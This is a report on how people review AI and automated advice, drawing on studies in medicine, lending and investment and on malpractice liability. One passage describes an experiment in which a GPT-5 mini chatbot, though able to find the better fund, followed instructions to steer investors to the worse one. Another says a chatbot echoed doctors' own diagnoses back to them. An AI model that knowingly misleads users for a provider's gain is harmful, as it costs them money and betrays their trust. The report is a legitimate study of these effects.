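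Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. Others made a decision first and could then change it, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or saw it only if they clicked a button. The researchers pooled these three designs and found no significant differences between them, so the results do not show that deciding first works better than waiting.

| Correct ingredient identified | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing designs |
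|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

With the forcing designs, people still followed the AI's wrong choice of ingredient 48% of the time, compared with 64% when they saw its choice immediately. Overall accuracy barely changed, which suggests that the designs also made people slightly less accurate when the AI was right. A rough calculation from the table puts accuracy in those cases at about 67% with the forcing designs and 72% without them. People did become better at telling right suggestions from wrong ones, since their accuracy rose 19 points when the AI was wrong and fell only about five when it was right.

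Participants found the forcing designs more complex, and they tended to trust and like a design less if it led to better answers when the AI was wrong. On the full task, which included choosing the best replacement, only people who enjoy effortful thinking clearly benefited when the AI was wrong. The others' gain was small enough that it could have been due to chance, although both groups got better at identifying the ingredient.

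Doctors diagnosing patients have more expertise and more at stake than people choosing ingredients online. Fogliato and colleagues tested the design on veterinary radiologists. Eleven saw the AI's output with the X-ray, and eight had to record their own findings before seeing the output. When the AI flagged a finding, 71% of the first group's answers agreed with it, compared with 65% of the second group's.

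On the findings where experts usually agree, the radiologists who decided first were right more often when the AI was wrong (66% against 62%) but less often when it was right (94% against 96%). These differences are small for a study with 19 participants. They fit a general reduction in the AI's influence better than an improved ability to spot its errors. The radiologists who decided first changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers after seeing the AI's output, or 5% of those that had disagreed with it. The AI was more accurate than they were, so they probably got some answers wrong by keeping their own.

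The reviewers who recorded a first answer took no longer over each X-ray than the other group, but rated the AI as less useful. They were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI. A hospital that adopts this design could require a second opinion for important disagreements, since the recorded first answers make them easy to find.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, tested whether doctors do better using AI from the start or after answering on their own. The study involved 70 US doctors and a customised GPT-4. One group could use the AI from the start. The other first answered each vignette with conventional resources, scoring 75%, then consulted the AI and revised their answers. The final scores were 85% for the AI-first group and 82% for the group that answered first, a difference that could be due to chance. On the final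 diagnosis and next steps alone, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher, a statistically significant difference.

When doctors gave their own answer before consulting the AI, consulting it raised their score for diagnosis and next steps in 36% of cases and lowered it in 8%. The trial included no deliberately wrong advice, so it shows what doctors lose by deciding first when the AI is good but provides little evidence of how well deciding first protects them when the AI is wrong.

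The doctors who answered first took an average of 688 seconds per case, compared with 631 for the others. That difference was not significant, but it grew to 92 seconds when the researchers excluded six doctors who had not followed the instructions. With that larger difference, a doctor would finish about 40 cases in eight hours instead of 46. At least 95% of each group said they would use the tool in their daily work, but the doctors had volunteered for a study of AI and were probably more enthusiastic than most.

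This trial also revealed a fault in how the AI gave its second opinion. The doctors pasted their own answers into the chatbot along with the case. It was told to analyse the case independently first, but in 48% of a sample of these cases its list of diagnoses included all three of the doctor's, compared with 3% when it had not seen any answers. A doctor who takes such agreement as confirmation is partly hearing their own opinion repeated. The hospital can prevent this by sending the AI the case without the doctor's answer.

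Judgement-first designs do not always work. *AI Watchdog* cites a study of 373 participants in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of AI recommendations on psychiatric assessments of the risk of violence. The designs were least effective for people who do not enjoy effortful thinking. A first judgement gives a reviewer something to compare with the AI's output, but it helps little if the reviewer made it carelessly or without a good basis.

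### What a field trial should compare

The most promising information a machine's maker can add to help reviewers separate right output from wrong is a signal specific to each case. Reasons for the output can also help if they are easy to verify. A general error rate, or a heatmap that few people can interpret, is more likely to change how much reviewers trust the machine than to help them find its errors. The machine influences reviewers less if they record their own judgement before seeing its output, but the clinical tests have not yet shown that this reduces the influence of wrong output much more than that of right output.

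Existing research makes it hard to say why a particular kind of information helps, because few studies measure attitudes, decisions and accuracy together. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review, found that only five of the studies it covered did so. It also found that wrong advice lowered clinicians' performance in nine of ten studies, and that in ten of 11, clinicians' attitudes to AI influenced whether they accepted its advice.

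A field trial could randomly assign real cases to four conditions, with every reviewer told the AI's error rate at that hospital:

| | AI output shown first | Own judgement recorded first |
|---|---|---|
| No case-specific signal | Condition 1 | Condition 2 |
| Traffic light | Condition 3 | Condition 4 |

Comparing the rows would show the effect of the traffic light, and comparing the columns would show the effect of deciding first. Condition 4 would also show whether a red light leads reviewers to reconsider an answer they have already recorded, which the radiologists in Fogliato and colleagues' study seldom did. Reviewers would have access to the same patient records in every condition, and computer logs would record whether they opened them.

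The errors should be ones the AI made itself, because inserted errors may be too easy for other models to detect. Researchers would identify these errors through follow-up. For each condition, they would count how many right and wrong outputs reviewers accepted, and measure how long each case took and how serious the remaining errors were. They could also recalculate the traffic light without the rating from the model that gave the advice, to see whether a fully independent signal would have marked more of the errors red.

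The trial should report separately on wrong outputs that got an orange or green light. If reviewers accept more of these than they do without a light, the signal is causing new errors while it prevents others. The hospital would then have to decide whether the errors the signal prevents matter more than the ones it causes, because reviewers can't tell which green lights are wrong.

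## Investment and lending decisions

Investors and loan officers also have to decide whether to follow a machine's advice, but their mistakes are harder to recognise than a doctor's. A patient either has pneumonia or doesn't, and later tests can often show which. Making a loan with a 5% chance of default may be a good decision at the right interest rate, yet about one in 20 such loans will default. A foolish investment can make money in a rising market. Anyone who judges a reviewer by how one loan turned out may therefore be blaming or rewarding them for luck.

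A lender seldom learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid, whereas a hospital can follow up the patients it sent home.

The adviser may also profit from the choice. A bank that earns more from one fund than another can set its software to recommend the more profitable one. The error is then deliberate, and better software would only make the advice more convincing.

### Two funds and two fees

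One way to rule out luck is to give investors a choice with a right answer. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, did this in an online experiment with 3,700 participants, most of them investors and the rest advisers or representatives of a bank. Each investor set up a savings plan with six payments, decided how much of each payment to put into a share fund, and then chose between two providers. Both funds tracked the same invented index, but one charged less for each purchase and the other took a smaller percentage of the final value.

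An example with rounder numbers shows why one fund is always better. Fund A charges 1 euro per purchase and takes 4% at the end. Fund B charges 2 euros per purchase and takes 2% at the end. If a saver pays in x euros, that payment is finally worth

(x − 1) × 0.96 × G in fund A

(x − 2) × 0.98 × G in fund B

where G is the growth of the index between the purchase and the withdrawal. G is the same for both funds, so it can't change which of them is better. The two are equal when 0.96x − 0.96 = 0.98x − 1.96, which gives x = 50.

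| Payment per period | Fund A, before growth | Fund B, before growth | Better fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 euros | 37.44 | 37.24 | A |
| 50 euros | 47.04 | 47.04 | Equal |
| 60 euros | 56.64 | 56.84 | B |
| 100 euros | 95.04 | 96.04 | B |

If the index doubles, the 40-euro payment is worth 74.88 euros in fund A and 74.48 in fund B. If it halves, the figures are 18.72 and 18.62. A saver who picks fund B has made a mistake either way, even though they make a large profit if the index doubles.

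The experiment used steeper fees. Investors had 100 units of play money per period, which the researchers later converted into pounds. One provider charged 2 units per purchase and 9% at the end, and the other charged 6 units and 3%. The first was better for payments of up to 66 units and the second for payments of 67 or more. Investors had to set their payment before they saw the exact fees.

### A chatbot with a fund to promote

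Three hundred investors chose without advice. Another 600 consulted a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, and 600 consulted the same chatbot under the name of their bank. Another 600 consulted a participant who acted as an adviser, and 200 consulted people who reported working as financial advisers. A random draw decided which fund each adviser, human or chatbot, should promote. The human advisers earned £2.50 if the investor chose that fund, while the chatbot only had instructions to promote it.

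Before the experiment, Greubel and colleagues asked the chatbot neutrally which fund was better, and it was right 99% of the time. Its wrong advice in the experiment therefore came from its instructions, not from an inability to do the calculation.

Without advice, 63.7% of investors chose the better fund. The table shows the percentage who did so with each kind of advice.

| Adviser | Better fund promoted | Worse fund promoted |
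|---|---|---|
| Neutral chatbot | 87.2 | 34.4 |
| Bank's chatbot | 90.0 | 35.2 |
| Participant acting as adviser | 80.1 | 48.8 |
| Professional adviser | 82.2 | 38.4 |

When the neutral chatbot promoted the worse fund, about 66 in 100 investors chose it. About 36 in 100 would have chosen it without advice, so the chatbot misled roughly 29 in 100. Both chatbots were clearly more persuasive than the untrained advisers. The comparison with professionals is less certain because far fewer investors consulted a professional, and for the worse fund the difference could easily be due to chance.

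It is unclear why the chatbot was so persuasive. Investors most often sent it a single message, and it argued mainly from the fees, as the human advisers did. Greubel and colleagues asked GPT-5 mini to rate how persuasive each conversation was from 1 to 9, and the chatbot's advice averaged 6.2, compared with 4.7 for the human advisers. In one analysis, these ratings accounted for most of the chatbot's advantage. But GPT-5 mini was rating its own advice, and it may give higher scores to writing in its own style. A second model, Claude Haiku 4.5, gave similar results, although both LLMs could have the same bias.

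*How AI Influences Financial Decisions* (2026), the University of Bayreuth's press release about the experiment, emphasises that biased advice can mislead even financially capable people. The evidence comes from investors who paid in 67 units or more, who had somewhat higher financial literacy than the others. Without advice, 87.7% of them chose the better fund, but only 48.4% did when the neutral chatbot promoted the worse one.

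The 87.7% may overstate how well these investors understood the choice. The better fund for them was the one with the lower percentage fee, but 72% of the investors who paid in less also chose that fund without advice, even though it was the wrong one for them. As Greubel and colleagues suggest, many people in both groups probably picked the lower percentage, a rule that happened to suit the larger investors. The chatbot's advice certainly led capable people to abandon a right answer, but some of them had reached it by a rule of thumb and had no calculation to support it.

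The published figures, regrouped by whether the advice was right, suggest that investors followed the chatbot about as readily when it misled them as when it helped. When the neutral chatbot promoted the fund with the lower purchase charge, it raised that fund's share by 46 percentage points among the smaller investors, for whom the advice was right, and by 39 points among the larger investors, for whom it was wrong. When it promoted the other fund, it raised that fund's share by 12 points among the smaller investors, for whom the advice was now wrong, and by 7 points among the larger investors, for whom it was right, though few of the larger investors were left to persuade.

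### Ignorance, neglect or six pence

Investors knew their payment and both fees, which was all the information they needed to find the error. Comparing the funds takes about a minute with a calculator, but some investors may not have known how to combine a fixed charge with a percentage, and others may have known but not bothered.

The popularity of the lower percentage fee suggests that many people didn't know. A saver who believes the percentage is what matters has no reason to calculate anything.

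Those who did know how to do the calculation had little to gain from it. An investor who paid in all 100 units would get 2 units more per payment from the better fund, before growth. With average growth over the six payments, that comes to about 22 units, or 6 pence. The expected gain ranged from almost nothing close to the threshold to at most about 9 pence for the smallest payments. Participants earned £4.46 on average, so it would be harsh to call someone negligent for not doing the calculation.

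Real savers can lose far more, because a fund that charges an extra half a percentage point a year reduces the final value of a lump sum by about 14% over 30 years. Someone who understands this and still doesn't compare the fees has been careless with their own money. An experiment could separate neglect from ignorance by raising the stakes for some investors and teaching others how to combine the fees. The higher stakes should help more if the problem is neglect, and the lesson should help more if it is ignorance.

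Unlike a radiologist or a loan officer, a saver has not been hired to check anything. The bank knows the fees and the payment, and could run the comparison every time its software gives advice. If the bank instead instructs the software to promote the worse fund, the bank is mostly at fault, even if the saver could easily have found the error.

### Telling customers about the conflict

Disclosing a conflict of interest, the usual remedy, made no measurable difference among investors who used the bank's chatbot. They knew that another participant, representing the bank, would receive a bonus that depended on their choice.

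However, the disclosure was vague and gave investors neither the size of the bonus nor the fund that would trigger it. A customer who hears only that the adviser may be biased has a reason to do the sum but no reason to prefer either fund. "The bank earns more if you choose fund B" would be more useful, because a customer who can't do the sum could at least favour the other fund. Even that may not be enough. Greubel and colleagues cite research on shopping chatbots in which explicitly labelling sponsored products did not significantly reduce the chatbot's influence.

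The European Union's AI Act requires providers to tell people that they are dealing with an AI, but this disclosure does not show whose interests the AI serves. EU investment law is stricter. A firm that gives personal investment advice must act in the client's best interests whether a person or a program gives the advice, and it may not reward staff for recommending one product when another would suit the client better. Greubel and colleagues want regulators to make clear that a similar rule applies to programming an AI to favour a product. In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates brokers and investment advisers, has stated that recommending the more expensive of two otherwise equal products is not in a retail customer's best interest.

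Greubel and colleagues propose an automatic screen. If two products offer the same benefits and one always pays less, the firm would have to record a reason specific to the client before recommending the worse one. This would catch the bad advice in their experiment without relying on the customer, but it would catch little else, because most products differ in more than their fees. A biased chatbot could still promote a fund that holds different shares, because that fund will do better than the alternative in some years and worse in others.

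They also suggest that unusually low customer satisfaction could trigger an audit. Investors rated the neutral chatbot 4.08 out of 5 when it promoted the better fund and 3.75 when it promoted the worse one. A bank might notice that gap across thousands of customers but would learn very little from a single customer's rating.

### Loan officers who overrule the model

Wang, Zhang and Lu (2025), in *The Power of Disagreement*, ran a field experiment in which professional evaluators assessed loan applications with an algorithm's recommendation. They varied whether the evaluators had limited or rich information about the applicant, and whether they could see the main factors behind the recommendation. Evaluators and algorithm together made better decisions than either did alone. This result is less common than it might seem, because human review often lowers the accuracy of a good algorithm.

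In Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, Lu explains how the evaluators improved on the algorithm's results. The algorithm was already very accurate, and agreeing with it was usually sensible. The improvement came from a few cases in which the evaluators corrected a mistake. Evaluators who disagreed too often made the results worse.

Wang and colleagues found that contradictions in the algorithm's own reasoning helped evaluators disagree with it in the right cases. Suppose it recommends rejecting an applicant, but the factors it lists are a steady income and a clean repayment record. The evaluator can see that something is wrong without being a better judge of credit than the algorithm. Other differences between the evaluators' judgement and the algorithm's also led to disagreement, but that disagreement did not improve decisions.

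Lu reports that showing evaluators the algorithm's reasons hardly changed how often they disagreed with it, but made their disagreements more accurate. Most of the benefit went to applicants whom the algorithm would have wrongly rejected, and loans to people who later defaulted did not rise significantly. However, an algorithm with a hidden flaw can give reasons that fit its recommendation perfectly, and the evaluator will then see nothing to object to.

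### What loan officers know and what tires them

*The Power of Disagreement* shows that people can improve on a lending model, but a larger study of everyday lending shows that their contribution can be uneven. In *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) examined 18,490 small-business loans that 24 officers at a Chinese lender approved in 2024. The company had relied on loan officers until 2020 and then on AI alone until mid-2023. It then brought people back, partly because a cap on interest rates stopped the AI from charging risky borrowers more. The AI analyses over 20,000 variables and recommends whether to lend, how much, at what rate and for how long. An officer then meets the applicant online for about half an hour and makes the final decision.

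The average loan earned 13,153 yuan in profit, compared with an estimated 12,109 yuan under the AI's recommendations. The officers' changes therefore raised profit by about 9% on average, but they made about 43% of the loans less profitable. The largest losses from these changes were also bigger than the largest gains.

The estimate of what the AI would have earned depends on large assumptions. The AI had recommended rejecting about 61% of these loans, and Chen and colleagues assumed that the company would have lent that money to other borrowers at the previous month's average rate. They also assumed that a borrower's risk of default would have been the same under the AI's terms. Very few borrowers failed to repay their loans, partly because the company pursues debts aggressively, so lending more usually meant earning more. Officers approved credit lines 27% larger than the AI recommended,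 at lower interest rates. In a year with more defaults, lending on those terms could have looked like a mistake.

The differences between loans are more informative than the average, because errors in the estimate should affect most kinds of loan similarly. The table converts the published results into percentage points of the amount lent. A difference of −1.00 means the officer's contribution was 1,000 yuan lower on a loan of 100,000 yuan.

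| Feature of the loan | Share of loans | Difference in the officer's contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Officer noted support from the borrower's family | 12.7% | +0.46 |
| Officer explained a lawsuit or odd cash flow | 15.0% | +0.44 |
| Officer noted the prospects of the business | 14.1% | +0.22 |
| Client or acquaintance had referred the borrower | 34.3% | +0.22 |
| Officer and borrower shared a home town | 5.0% | −1.00 |
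| Officer was behind colleagues in approvals | 41.1% | −0.70 |
| Borrower had loans from other lenders | 38.3% | −1.47 |
| Officer requested documents the AI had already processed | 17.6% | −0.48 |
| Officer decided on a working day near a holiday | 5.0% | −0.38 |
| Officer decided during the busiest hours | 25.6% | −0.23 |

Officers helped most when they knew something the AI didn't. One wrote that a borrower's two daughters had few debts and were willing to support the business. Another had asked a colleague who knew the borrower's family. A lender could give such facts to the AI, but somebody would still have to ask the questions and decide whether to believe the answers.

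Personal ties had the opposite effect. The company assigned applications to officers at random, so officers could not choose borrowers from their own home town, which makes this comparison fairer than most of the others. Favouritism seems to have outweighed any useful private knowledge an officer had from sharing a home town with the borrower.

Chen and colleagues treat two of the features as signs of algorithm aversion. Borrowers with several loans are complicated cases, which the AI should handle better than people, and an officer who asks for documents that the AI has already processed presumably doesn't trust it. One officer told them that "with more than ten years of experience, we have better judgement than the model". But a careful officer may instead have asked for the documents because something about the application looked wrong. Such checks were associated with less profitable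 changes, but the results don't show that checking caused them.

The employer created some of these conditions. It put up a large screen that showed each officer's progress in real time, and Chen and colleagues report that it did so deliberately to create peer pressure. Officers who had fallen behind then made worse decisions. An officer who approves a poor loan to catch up has done something wrong, but the company is also responsible because it added to the pressure.

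In July 2024 the company added the default rate of officers' past loans to their performance reviews, giving it the same weight as the number of approvals. Private knowledge about family support and business prospects then added more to profits, and the effects of home-town ties and remote branches faded. But signs of distrust in the AI were associated with larger losses than before, tiredness began to have an effect, and the officers who lagged behind did even worse. Accountability seems to have made officers try harder, which helped when they had useful knowledge but hurt when they wrongly believed they had it. The company also separated its lending and sales departments at about the same time, so the new reviews may not explain all of these changes.

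### Where the machine lends better alone

Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2025), in *Rise of the Machines*, compared human and automated decisions on car loans in a randomised experiment. The algorithm produced 10.2% higher profits and 6.8% lower default rates. It and the human underwriters did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans, but the underwriters did much worse on riskier and more complex ones, while the algorithm's performance stayed fairly steady. The algorithm's advantage was also greater where the underwriters' interests were most likely to conflict with the lender's.

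This finding seems to contradict the Chinese results, but the experiment compared people with a machine and did not test people who review a machine's recommendations. The two studies largely agree on the details. In both, loan officers did badly when a case involved many figures or they had a personal reason to approve it. The Chinese officers' one advantage was the half hour they spent with each borrower.

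Discretion can also help when a lender has little data. Chen and colleagues cite a 2020 field experiment by Costello, Down and Mehta in which suppliers used an automated recommendation to decide how much credit to extend to their customers. The researchers gave half of the suppliers more freedom to depart from the recommendation. Credit risk fell further in that group, especially for private companies without social media accounts, for which the automated system presumably had less data.

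Based on these results, a lender could let the model assess the borrower's accounts and other debts, and ask officers to report what they learned in the interview and explain any change they make to the recommended terms. Officers with ties to the borrower should pass the case to someone else. None of these studies tested that arrangement as a whole.

### A banker's name on the advice

A reviewer can influence customers without improving the AI's output. In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) traced AI advice through human review to the people who acted on it. They worked with a large German savings bank that was considering offering its customers personal loans as an investment. Their AI predicted defaults with 73% accuracy. Twenty-seven bankers each assessed ten loans, first alone and then with the AI's risk estimate, and earned ten euros if a randomly chosen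 recommendation proved right.

The bankers took the AI's estimates into account but did not always follow them, recommending the same decision as the AI 70% of the time. Their recommendations were three percentage points less accurate than the AI's, a difference that could be due to chance. Their review therefore changed many of the AI's recommendations without visibly improving them, although with 27 bankers and 24 loans, the experiment could have been too small to detect a slight benefit or harm.

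The researchers then approached customers in two of the bank's branches and analysed the answers of 130. Each customer decided whether to invest 100 euros in each of ten loans, received advice, and decided again. One group received advice from the AI, and a second received it from a banker working with the AI. A third group received the same advice as the second but was told only about the banker. On the four loans for which the AI and the bankers gave identical advice, 79% of final decisions matched that advice when customers knew that a banker was involved, compared with 68% when it came from the AI alone.

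Customers followed the banker who worked with AI about as closely as the banker who seemed to work alone, so they probably weren't reasoning that two advisers are better than one. A further online experiment suggested that people followed advice involving a human out of emotional trust rather than because they expected it to be more accurate. They felt more comfortable with such advice, particularly for riskier loans.

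These customers benefited because the advice was right for seven of the ten loans. With bad advice, the same reassurance would have cost them money. Customers will assume that somebody has checked the AI's output. A banker who signs it off without improving it still makes them more likely to act on it, and the banker and the bank are both responsible for that.

In the fund experiment, by contrast, people followed the chatbot more than human advisers. The results may differ because the experiments varied different things. Greubel and colleagues let chatbots and people write their own advice, so the chatbot's advice could have been more persuasive. On the four matching loans, Yang and colleagues gave everyone the same advice and changed only its stated source. If a chatbot's wording persuades people and a human name reassures them, a bank might get both effects by putting an employee's name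 on text written by a chatbot. Neither experiment tested that combination.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, the US stockbroker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because of a fault in the program that sent its customers' orders to the stock exchanges, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). It was one of the most expensive automation failures at a financial firm, and it involved no AI.

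The program still contained an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005, programmers moved the part that counted how many shares an order had already bought or sold, and did not test the old function afterwards. Without the count, the function would not stop once an order was filled. In late July 2012, Knight installed new code on seven of the eight servers that ran the program; a technician missed the eighth. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on the old function, so customers' orders now triggered that function on the eighth server.

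From about 8 a.m., an internal system sent staff 97 emails that named the old function and reported an error. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. When the market opened at 9:30, the eighth server began sending orders without stopping. Senior staff soon saw a huge position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. Their monitoring screen didn't show the limit or raise an alarm, and it fell behind when trading was heavy.

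Knight had no procedure for such an emergency, so its technicians searched for the fault while the program kept trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working, which made those servers fail in the same way. In 45 minutes the program turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, or about 1,500 a second.

Nobody was weighing a machine's advice, so this was not automation bias in the usual sense. The unread emails resemble an omission error, but the system did report the problem, in a form that people had learned to ignore. The technician made an ordinary slip that a second person could have found by checking the list of servers, but Knight had no written rule that required a second check.

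The SEC brought its case against the firm, finding that Knight lacked basic safeguards, such as an automatic comparison of the orders leaving the program with those that had entered it, and a limit that would stop trading when the firm's total exposure grew too large. Knight had received a warning the year before, when staff mistakenly used test data for real trading and lost nearly $7.5 million. It fixed that problem without asking whether other systems could fail in a similar way. Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings (SEC press release, 2013), so no court tested them.

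A person can't review 1,500 trades a second. Better-trained staff might have read the emails or shut the program down sooner, but even ten minutes of hesitation would have been expensive. With a machine this fast, the useful human decisions come earlier, when people set its limits and check the installation.

### What carries over to diagnosis

The finding about contradictory reasons should also apply to doctors. An LLM that recommends surgery but cites normal test results gives a doctor the same kind of clue the loan evaluators used, and the doctor can notice it without knowing how the model works. Private knowledge matters in both fields. Loan officers get it from interviews and doctors get it from the patient's history, which improved radiologists' estimates when the AI had only the X-ray.

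Tiredness and targets probably affect reviewers in hospitals too, since hospitals also have busy hours and count cases. But the size of the effects in lending can't be used to estimate their size in hospitals, because profit on a small-business loan has no obvious equivalent in a patient's health.

A lender can also accept a pattern of errors that a hospital could not. If officers make 43% of loans less profitable but raise total profit, the company is better off because it collects the gains and bears the losses. In a hospital, one patient's better diagnosis doesn't help another patient whose correct diagnosis a reviewer changed to a wrong one. Hospitals still have to choose policies by their average results, but they have more reason to ask who is harmed and how badly.

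The fund choice has a right answer that anyone can calculate, but few diagnoses do. Some other medical decisions come close. A doctor can recalculate a drug dose from the patient's weight, so one who accepts a tenfold overdose without checking has a much weaker excuse than a radiologist who misreads a faint shadow. The doctor also has far more at stake than six pence and, unlike the saver, a professional duty to check.

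Conflicts of interest could arise in medicine if a drug company paid for a chatbot that recommends treatments. Doctors would be harder to mislead than savers in some ways, because they know the alternatives and can look up the evidence. But they could not show with a quick calculation that the recommended drug was the worse one. Even with a notice that the company had paid for the advice, they would not know which recommendations the payment had affected.

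## When following the machine is negligent

A doctor who accepts a wrong output has made a mistake, but not necessarily a negligent one. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues explain in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (2026) that a patient in the United States or Germany has to prove that the doctor owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused an injury. English law requires much the same. Courts judge a breach against the standard of care, which is what a reasonably competent professional would have done.

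### One misdiagnosis

Multiple myeloma is a cancer of plasma cells, a type of white blood cell. One condition for diagnosis is that abnormal plasma cells make up at least 10% of a bone marrow sample. Experienced specialists can disagree about which borderline cells to count. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (Gitau, 2026) gives the example of an AI that rates a cell 52% likely to be a plasma cell and 48% likely to be something else, but reports only "plasma cell".

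Suppose such an AI reports 12% for a patient whose true figure is 7%, and her other tests are inconclusive. A pathologist glances at the screen and signs the report. The patient has chemotherapy for a cancer she doesn't have, and the drugs permanently damage her nerves.

The two sides would argue about breach and causation, since duty and damage are easy to establish. The pathologist owed the patient the same duty with the AI as without it, and nerve damage is plainly an injury. If a colleague had spotted the error before treatment began, the patient would have had little to claim for, however careless the pathologist had been.

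English courts use the Bolam test, named after a 1957 case, to decide whether a doctor breached their duty. A doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion would support what they did, provided that opinion withstands logical analysis. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT), a government-backed legal group, published a statement on how English law applies to harm from AI. The statement does not bind the courts, but they will probably consider it. In *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), Clyde & Co expects the Bolam test to remain central and the meaning of reasonable care to depend on the profession, the task and the situation.

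The patient's expert might say that competent pathologists recount the borderline cells whenever the figure is close to 10%. The pathologist's expert might reply that many accept an approved system's figure after checking a sample of its cells. If the court finds the second practice reasonable, a pathologist who checked a sample was not negligent, even though the result was wrong. The pathologist in this example only glanced at the screen, so would probably be in breach under either practice.

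### Automation bias as an excuse or as proof

The pathologist could argue that automation bias affects nearly everyone and that people often don't notice it. That may explain the mistake, but it doesn't excuse it, just as a wandering mind doesn't excuse a driver. English law makes no allowance for inexperience either, because it judges junior doctors by the post they hold. A junior who is unsure can usually meet the standard by asking a senior colleague to check.

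The patient also cannot prove negligence by showing that the pathologist was biased. A careful pathologist might count the borderline cells, move their estimate part of the way towards the AI's figure, which is often sensible, and still end up on the wrong side of the 10% cutoff.

The number of people who make the same mistake also matters less than one might expect. Nearly all the pilots in the false fire-warning trials shut down a healthy engine, although they agreed afterwards that the warning alone was not enough reason to do so. The Bolam test depends on what responsible professionals consider proper, which can differ from what most of them do under pressure. But if nearly every pathologist missed the error even after a careful recount, that would be good evidence that reasonable care does not catch it.

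Lawyers who cite invented cases have a much weaker defence, because looking up a citation takes a minute or two and every lawyer knows how to do it, whereas checking a borderline cell requires the same difficult judgement as classifying it. *Legal statement on liability for AI harms* (Hughes-Williams and Brain, 2026) describes the UKJT's example of a barrister who uses AI to prepare submissions and fails to remove court decisions that the AI made up. The barrister has breached their duty and may be in contempt of court. In real cases, lawyers have had to pay costs or face their regulator.

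### Proving the cause

A careless pathologist isn't liable for harm that reasonable care would not have prevented. An English court decides whether proper care would probably have prevented it. If 60 in 100 careful pathologists would have noticed that the AI's figure was too high, the patient wins on this point. If only 40 would have, she normally gets nothing from this claim, rather than 40% of the damages.

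A claim against the AI's maker would depend partly on whether the wrong output caused the pathologist's mistake. Experiments that include an unaided group can help here. If wrong output multiplies the risk of a mistake by R, the probability that it caused a particular mistake is roughly

1 − 1/R

This probability is more than 50% only if R is greater than 2. R is about 3 in Southern's ECG experiment, which gives a probability of 66%, but only 1.26 in the four healthcare studies that Goddard pooled, which gives 21%. A patient could therefore succeed or fail depending on whether the evidence is Southern's experiment or Goddard's average. The formula also assumes that wrong output never prevents a mistake, and that the average risk in an experiment applies to the particular doctor.

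A record of the pathologist's first reading would be better evidence. If the pathologist wrote down 7% before seeing the AI's 12% and then changed the reading, the AI very probably caused the change. The record would help the patient's claim against the maker, but it would also show that the pathologist had abandoned a correct answer.

Missing records can count against whoever should have kept them. *You could be liable for not using AI* (Mandagere, 2026) explains that courts may treat a claimant's evidence generously if the defendant's own breach made the facts hard to prove. The UKJT suggests that this could apply to a professional who should have recorded a decision about an output's reliability but didn't. Experts could also fill gaps with experiments, such as showing the same bone marrow sample to other pathologists with and without the AI's figure.

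### What the hospital and the maker owe

The patient would probably sue the hospital. An employer is liable for its employees' negligence at work, and hospitals also owe patients a duty that they cannot delegate. Clyde & Co says that an NHS Trust (the public body that runs a hospital) is therefore unlikely to escape liability by arguing that the AI was defective. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) adds that an organisation with such a duty can be liable even if it was not negligent in allowing people to use the AI.

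The hospital could then try to recover some of the money from the maker, under their contract or a 1978 law on sharing liability. If a court awarded the patient £500,000 and set the maker's share at 40%, the hospital would recover £200,000. When several parties' failures combine to cause a single injury, a court may accept proof that each failure contributed materially to it, even if none was enough to cause it alone.

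In the UKJT's example of an AI that reads scans, the developer may owe the patient its own duty if it knew, or should have known, that errors were likely, that radiologists would find them hard to detect, and that they would cause harm. Evidence that an error was hard to see can therefore weaken the case against the doctor and strengthen the case against the developer. The developer of the plasma-cell AI would struggle to blame the pathologist for trusting doubtful classifications if its software hid how uncertain they were.

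A negligence claim against the maker may still fail if a reasonable programmer would have found the fault hard to predict. Under the UK's Consumer Protection Act 1987, a claim over a defective product does not require proof of negligence, but software alone may not count as a product. Clyde & Co suggests that the Act might cover radiology equipment with built-in AI but not a chatbot. The Law Commission plans to review the definition of a product. Until the law is clearer, a patient whose doctor reasonably relied on a chatbot's wrong answer may struggle to find anyone to sue except the hospital.

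Lack of training is a weak defence for the pathologist against the patient's claim. The UKJT's analysis says that professionals who don't understand an AI tool will find it harder to show that they used it with reasonable care. But the lack of training also counts against a hospital that introduced the tool without teaching anyone how it fails. Sending staff on a general AI course may not be enough to protect it, since the AI-trained doctors in Pakistan still did worse when the advice was flawed. The hospital would have a stronger defence if it had trained staff on this tool's errors and given them enough time to check for those errors.

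### Following wrong output or rejecting right output

A pathologist could also be sued for wrongly overriding the AI, for example if it correctly reported 12%, the pathologist changed the figure to 7%, and the patient's cancer went untreated. The UKJT suggests that professionals could also be negligent for not using AI at all. Its example is a radiologist who has no logical reason for ignoring a system that is good at finding tumours.

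For *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer surveyed a representative sample of about 2,000 US adults in March 2020 to find out how potential jurors would judge such decisions. Each participant read one of four versions of a case in which a doctor chooses a chemotherapy dose for a woman with ovarian cancer. The AI recommends either the standard dose of 900 mg or a non-standard dose of 4,500 mg, and the doctor accepts or rejects its advice. The patient is harmed in every version. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision. The researchers excluded about a third of participants, mostly for failing comprehension checks, but report that including everyone gave similar results.

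Tacconelli and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with 1,202 US adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German doctors. They included doctors because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts. The table regroups the average ratings by the dose the doctor gave.

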